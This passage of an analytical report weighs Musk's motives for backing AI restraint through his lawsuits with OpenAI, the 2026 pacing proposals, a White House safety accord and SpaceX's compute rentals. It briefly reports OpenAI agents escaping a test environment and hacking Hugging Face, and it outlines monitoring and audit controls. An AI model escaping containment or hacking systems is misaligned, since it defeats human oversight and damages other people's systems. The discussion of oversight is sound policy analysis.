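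The "jackass" remark is the more serious of the two because it dates from Musk's time at OpenAI, so it had nothing to do with xAI. His emails from those years suggest he may have thought losing to Google was the greater danger. If so, his concern was real, but it made him impatient with caution at his own lab.

### A safer structure he did not choose

Musk's main argument at the trial was that the profit motive makes AI more dangerous. When Savitt asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Savitt then asked whether xAI therefore suffered from that risk, and Musk answered, "Yes".

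This admission is more damaging than the general charge of hypocrisy, because competitive pressure can explain why a worried developer races but not why Musk gave xAI a structure he considered less safe. When Savitt asked why he had never started another nonprofit, Musk said he had already created OpenAI and asked, "Why would I create another one?" That answer does not explain why, when he did create another lab, he chose to run it for profit.

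Musk could have made a better defence by arguing that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete. OpenAI's founders, including Musk, had reached that conclusion in 2017. But the same argument justifies OpenAI's change of structure, so using it would have weakened his case. He said instead that for-profit companies can be good for society, and that he objected to turning a charity into one.

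Musk also admitted that xAI had, to some extent, "distilled" OpenAI's models (Semafor, *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models*, 2026). Distilling means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Savitt's side asked why he had used OpenAI's technology this way if he thought it was dangerous, and he said it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI" (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, 2026).

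The admission is weak evidence of whether Musk fears AI, since xAI was learning from models that already existed. It is more relevant to whether he wanted a pause to slow xAI's rivals, because a company that is behind gains less from halting the leader if it can copy the leader's models.

### Extinction and irony

The judge barred Musk's expert witness, Stuart Russell, who had also signed the pause letter, from discussing extinction or catastrophe, so jurors heard little about the danger Musk says he fears most. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, protested that the risk was real and that "we all could die". The judge replied, "I believe that you believe that," and added that it was ironic that Musk was developing the same technology. According to *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026), she also said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

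She meant that the case was about a charity, not AI safety. She made these comments during an argument about evidence, before the jury came in, so they are not a finding that Musk was insincere. Later in the trial, when Molo complained of another irony, she told him the "entire trial" was one.

The ruling limits what anyone can learn from the trial about Musk's sincerity. OpenAI's lawyers could suggest that he was a hypocrite, but neither side could argue at length about the danger of AI or about which company handled it better. Some jurors submitted questions about AI safety, but the judge did not let the lawyers answer them.

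### The other lawsuits

The legal fight continued after the trial. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of persuading one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, to steal trade secrets, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI did so (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). X and xAI also sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in 2025, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. A jury will hear that case in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters.

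| Case | Main complaint | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's first suit (February 2024) | OpenAI broke its founding agreement | Musk withdrew it in June 2024 |
| Musk's second suit (August 2024) | OpenAI betrayed a charity | In May 2026 the judge dismissed two claims as too late and a third because it depended on one of them, and Musk said he would appeal |
| OpenAI's counterclaims (April 2025) | Musk used a sham bid to damage a competitor | Undecided at the time of the verdict, with no known ruling since |
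| xAI's trade-secret suit | OpenAI induced an engineer to steal secrets | Judge dismissed it in June 2026 |
| X and xAI's Texas suit (2025) | Apple and OpenAI are monopolising chatbots | Apple settled in September 2026, and the case against OpenAI goes to trial in March 2027 |

### How much the feud explains

The feud explains the lawsuits and the bid better than it explains Musk's support for restraint. Winning the Oakland case would have weakened OpenAI without restricting what Google, Anthropic or xAI could develop. That would make AI safer only if OpenAI were unusually dangerous. Musk may believe it is, but he could still have asked for remedies aimed at safety, such as outside testing of OpenAI's models. By the time of the trial, he was seeking remedies that concerned money, management and corporate structure.

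Musk's feud with OpenAI could explain the timing and target of the pause letter, but not why he warned about AI and donated to safety research before OpenAI existed, or why he supported SB 1047, which would have bound xAI too. He also agreed with Altman in September 2026 about pacing AI development while still suing Altman's company, which would be odd if he mainly wanted to hurt OpenAI.

### Hostility or rivalry

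Musk's feud with OpenAI might be personal, meaning that he would accept losses to hurt it even if xAI gained nothing, or commercial, meaning that he attacks it because it has the customers he wants. OpenAI's lawyers argued both, saying that he was jealous and that he wanted to harm a competitor. Musk testified that xAI was "technically a competitor but much, much smaller". Its size doesn't make a commercial motive less likely, since a small competitor may have the most to gain from a leader's troubles.

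Comparing how Musk treats other strong competitors can help separate them. All five cases in the table involve OpenAI, and none includes a suit by Musk or his companies against Google or Anthropic. This suggests hostility, but because Musk had given OpenAI money, he could accuse it of betraying his donations, a claim he could not make against Google.

Another test is whether Musk accepts losses to hurt OpenAI. The trial forced him to admit under oath, shortly before SpaceX's share offering, that xAI had copied from a competitor and carried a safety risk. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes an analysis saying that most legal analysts considered his case weak. He pressed on, even though any damages would have gone to charity. A purely commercial owner might have settled. But the possible reward was enormous even without the money, because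 a win could have removed the market leader's management and disrupted its plans to sell shares. Hostility explains his persistence only slightly better than commercial interest does.

Settlement terms could provide clearer evidence of Musk's motives. Apple and Musk's companies have not disclosed theirs, and OpenAI asked the court for access to them (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). If Apple agreed to give Grok a better place on the iPhone, the Texas suit was probably about business. The same test would apply to a settlement with OpenAI. A business rival would settle for customers, data or money, while someone with a personal grudge would insist on Altman's departure. Someone worried about safety would settle for enforceable safety commitments and offer to accept the same ones at xAI.

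Musk's private messages from March 2023 would be the most direct evidence of his motive. If he told Birchall or his first recruits that a pause would give them time to catch up, it would be much more likely that he supported one to slow competitors, whereas the feud would be the much more likely motive if he wrote mainly about punishing Altman. OpenAI had every reason to show the jury such a message, but none of the main court reports mentions one. This counts only slightly in Musk's favour, because the judge had restricted the trial to a dispute about a charity and OpenAI may not have needed to use everything it found.

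## The 2026 call to slow down, the White House accord and renting chips to rivals

On 12 September 2026, less than four months after losing to OpenAI in court, Musk publicly agreed with a proposal to slow down AI development from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor that was then in the lead. Musk's incentives had changed since he signed the pause letter in 2023. His AI company was still behind, but by November SpaceX was earning more than half of its revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, so a slowdown could hurt its best customers.

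### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

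He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
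3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others. The second and third steps depend on competitors and governments, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult.

Amodei also wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now. Musk therefore agreed with an essay that dismissed the letter he had signed three years earlier. The two positions are compatible, since someone could reasonably want a slowdown at both times, but Musk did not say whether he accepted Amodei's view of the letter.

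### Musk's reply and Altman's

Musk replied on X within hours. His whole answer was "Dario is right", according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. Altman also agreed that day, saying that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps that promise. Neither Musk nor SpaceX is known to have made any commitment in response to the essay. Musk could easily have made the same promise as Altman, because letting a few evaluators into his company would not have slowed its work or required an agreement with anyone.

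By Wheatley's account, Musk posted his reply before Altman did, so he was agreeing with Amodei and not with Altman, whom he was still fighting in court. Amodei had also cited a failure at OpenAI as one of his two main reasons, and Musk may have enjoyed endorsing that part. His post is therefore weaker evidence against the feud explanation than a joint statement with Altman would have been.

Four weeks earlier, in August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools, and Musk joined a video meeting with its staff the same day. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, adds that Musk contrasted the unit with Tesla and SpaceX, which he considered dominant in their industries.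 Pearl concluded that SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

Musk could sincerely hold both positions, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the follower races while the leader waits. But Amodei's first worry was AI that builds better AI, and coding is one of the main skills such a system needs. If Musk agreed with Amodei about that, he had a reason to explain publicly how Cursor and SpaceX would use their coding models safely. Instead, SpaceX released its next model, Grok 4.7, nine days after his post.

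### Silence after Trump's rejection

President Trump rejected Amodei's idea almost at once, arguing that it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech reports that by 17 September neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position they had taken on the 12th. He calls this cowardice and says Musk had lost nothing by agreeing with Amodei.

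Grech's criticism is partly unfair, because three days is a short time and Altman had already promised to act. Musk or Altman may also have argued with Trump in private. But Musk is not known to have publicly defended the idea since then either, although he owns a social network and often uses it to comment on many subjects.

SpaceX's dependence on government contracts gave Musk a strong commercial reason to stay quiet. He had endorsed SB 1047 even though some of his allies opposed it. But in September 2026 he supported a slowdown when the heads of the two leading companies also supported it, and said no more once the president opposed it. This is only moderate evidence against sincere concern, because a worried person might decide that quarrelling with Trump would achieve nothing.

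### The lawsuit over an agreement to slow down

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and subscribers could argue that a slowdown would give them worse chatbots for their money.

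The claim looks especially weak against SpaceX. Musk's three words were an opinion about an essay, and SpaceX kept buying companies and releasing models. Unless the subscribers have other evidence of an agreement, they will have to explain what SpaceX agreed to do.

The lawsuit gives Musk a better excuse for his later silence, since lawyers usually tell clients not to discuss the subject of a case. But it can't explain why he said nothing between Trump's attack on 14 September and the filing four days later. Competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own or inviting evaluators in. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

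### The White House accord

On 29 September, Musk and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Unlike his post, Musk's signature committed his company, so the accord was the closest SpaceX came that autumn to a company position on restraint.

The accord has four layers of controls, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in detail. The companies and Trump's AI task force set dates for the controls on 3 December. The table combines that description with the dates in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) and a Chinese financial news item, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026).

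| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Publish a plan for technical controls by the end of December, and set minimum standards by the end of January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
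| External auditor | Judge independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | January 2027 |

The accord sets safety precautions but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. It also falls short of Amodei's first step, because an auditor who reviews a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

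Nobody can enforce the accord because it creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing its deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law but did not ask for that.

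Signing was easy for Musk because five other companies were making the same promises and the president wanted him to sign. Refusing would have done him more harm than signing, so his signature is weak evidence of his motives.

Carrying out the promises would reveal more, because SpaceX's AI unit had previously left risk decisions to its own staff. SB 1047 would also have required an external auditor, so Musk has now voluntarily promised something he once said California should probably require.

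The board committee may be the hardest promise to keep in substance. Musk controls SpaceX, so he could presumably replace directors who objected to a model he wanted to release. The committee could still be useful, since a director who resigned over safety would attract attention, but it would not be independent of him in the way the accord intends.

SpaceX was one of the companies at the December meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Its attendance is the only public sign of compliance so far. It is not known to have chosen an auditor or formed an internal team, but it has not broken its promise, because the first deadline is more than three weeks away.

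### Earning rent from the leaders

In another gloomy assessment, Musk told employees in November that the company was falling behind in AI, according to a New York Times report based on three unnamed people and relayed in Faisal (2026), *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. He also said that the money each chip earned mattered more than a model's test scores, and warned that a company that couldn't cover the cost of its chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

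Musk reportedly also renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Musk had threatened to fire engineers who wasted chips and had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, the company's image generator.

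It is not clear whether Musk was giving up or trying to provoke his engineers. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) treats the remark as an admission that SpaceX could not compete. But he had told Cursor's staff much the same thing in August to urge them on, and the name of the group chat sounds more like a taunt than a business plan. His remarks do show that he thought SpaceX was behind, even after its models had improved that summer.

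Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month in rent once SpaceX delivers the last of the capacity Anthropic ordered, which is due in December. Google pays roughly $800 million a month. Together they will pay $3.9 billion a month, or nearly $47 billion a year. The monthly total is more than the whole AI segment, including X, took in during 2025.

The agreements run until around 2029, but Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, warns that a short exit clause could undo the whole bet. If the notice period were three months, for example, SpaceX could count on only about $12 billion at any time, roughly a tenth of what the contracts promise over their remaining life. About four-fifths of the rent also comes from one customer, Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed the slowdown.

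### What a slowdown would do to SpaceX

In 2023 a halt could only help Musk's company commercially. By late 2026 a slowdown could help SpaceX by giving its models time to catch up, but could also hurt it by reducing the leading AI companies' need for its chips.

Suppose that success in AI is worth V dollars to SpaceX, and that a slowdown raises its chance of success by p but cuts the rent by a fraction f for T months. The expected gain is then roughly p × V, and the loss is roughly f × $3.9 billion × T. A purely strategic owner would want the slowdown only if the gain were larger than the loss.

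V, the value of being a leader, is very uncertain, but Basu mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, which can serve as a stand-in. The value of f is also uncertain, but Gan's race model, in which racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, is a starting point. If a slowdown made labs halve that research and rent proportionally fewer chips, the rent would fall by a quarter.

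| Effect on the rent | Lost rent | Rise in SpaceX's chance of success needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter for a year | $11.7 billion | 0.8 percentage points |
| Falls by half for a year | $23.4 billion | 1.7 percentage points |
| Anthropic leaves 30 months early | $93 billion | 6.6 percentage points |
| Anthropic and Google both leave 30 months early | $117 billion | 8.4 percentage points |

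In Gan's model, a halt that stops only the leader until two laggards catch up raises each laggard's chance of winning by about 11 percentage points. That is more than enough to offset any of the losses in the table, so with these numbers a strategic owner of SpaceX should support a halt that binds only the leaders, even if they stopped renting his chips. But if a rule delays every lab equally, SpaceX gains no commercial advantage to offset any lost rent.

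Amodei's proposal is somewhere between these cases. He wants common limits for all frontier developers in democratic countries, presumably including SpaceX, but limits on the most capable models might leave a developer that is behind some room to catch up. Whether SpaceX would benefit depends on details that Amodei did not specify in his September essay.

The result is also sensitive to the value of success. If V were $250 billion, xAI's reported value when SpaceX bought it, a rise of 4.7 points would be needed to offset losing a quarter of the rent for a year, and 9.4 points to offset losing half. Offsetting the permanent loss of both customers would take almost 47 points, far more than any halt could plausibly provide. An owner who doubts that his company can become a leader should therefore prefer to keep the rent.

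The calculation probably overstates the loss in some respects. SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else or use them to train Grok, and Anthropic and Google would still need computing power to serve their customers. Safety research also uses chips, so a developer that slowed capability research might not rent fewer.

The gain from catching up is also probably smaller than 11 points, because SpaceX has rented the leaders much of the computing power it would need to catch up quickly. It may also need their rent to train its own models. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would get the chips back but lose much of the income that helped pay for them.

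Strategic self-interest therefore no longer clearly predicts whether Musk would support a slowdown. Holding back the leaders could help Grok catch up, but it could also reduce his income from chips if they bought less capacity, so his position should depend on which matters more to him. His November remarks suggest that income was becoming more important, which would help to explain why he didn't campaign for the slowdown he had endorsed in September. But concern about Trump would also explain his silence, so we can't tell from it which effect he thought was larger.

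If Musk wanted above all to slow the leading AI developers, he would not rent them chips. He may have decided that Anthropic was a relatively safe developer, in which case renting to it is compatible with worrying about AI. His feud with OpenAI is now a slightly better explanation than it was before, since he is strengthening two of its main competitors. But the $3.9 billion a month he receives in rent is a sufficient reason by itself.

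### When the leaders ask for restraint

The September 2026 call was very different from the pause letter because it came from the companies it would restrain. The head of the leading company made the proposal, and the head of OpenAI accepted it.

Employees had already pushed them in that direction. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter that summer calling for the ability to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. He does not mention an endorsement from SpaceX.

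This time, people therefore suspected the leader. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is reassuring for a leader, but it means a laggard might have to stay behind.

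A laggard acting strategically should have been wary of such a plan, so Musk's agreement could be weak evidence that his concern was sincere. The evidence is weak because he didn't accept any particular limit. He could support the plan while the leaders were restraining themselves and object later if regulators tried to apply it to SpaceX.

The leaders' support also weakened Musk's old argument that a pause was unrealistic. He had a point in 2023, because no leading developer was willing to stop. By September 2026 the heads of the two leading companies were saying they wanted to slow down, so a promise from Musk to observe whatever limits they accepted would have been much more useful than in 2023. He made no such promise in 2023 and is not known to have made one in 2026.

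### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic went further in November. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

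The delay reduced Anthropic's lead, but its direct effect on safety is probably small. Smaller research projects continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The delay is mainly valuable as an example. Amodei argues that a leading company can get its competitors to adopt better practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

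He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. If Congress passed such a law, it would bind SpaceX as well as Anthropic. Musk is not known to have taken a position on it.

SpaceX is also not known to have delayed a training run or held back a model in response. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has separate parts on Anthropic's voluntary measures and OpenAI's wish to pace development, but none on SpaceX. Mowshowitz published it on 2 December, two days after Amodei's announcement, so SpaceX had had little time to respond.

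A delay is also an unfair test of a company that is still catching up, but being behind is not a reason to keep evaluators out. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun doing so. SpaceX could let evaluators in without pausing training or giving up rental income.
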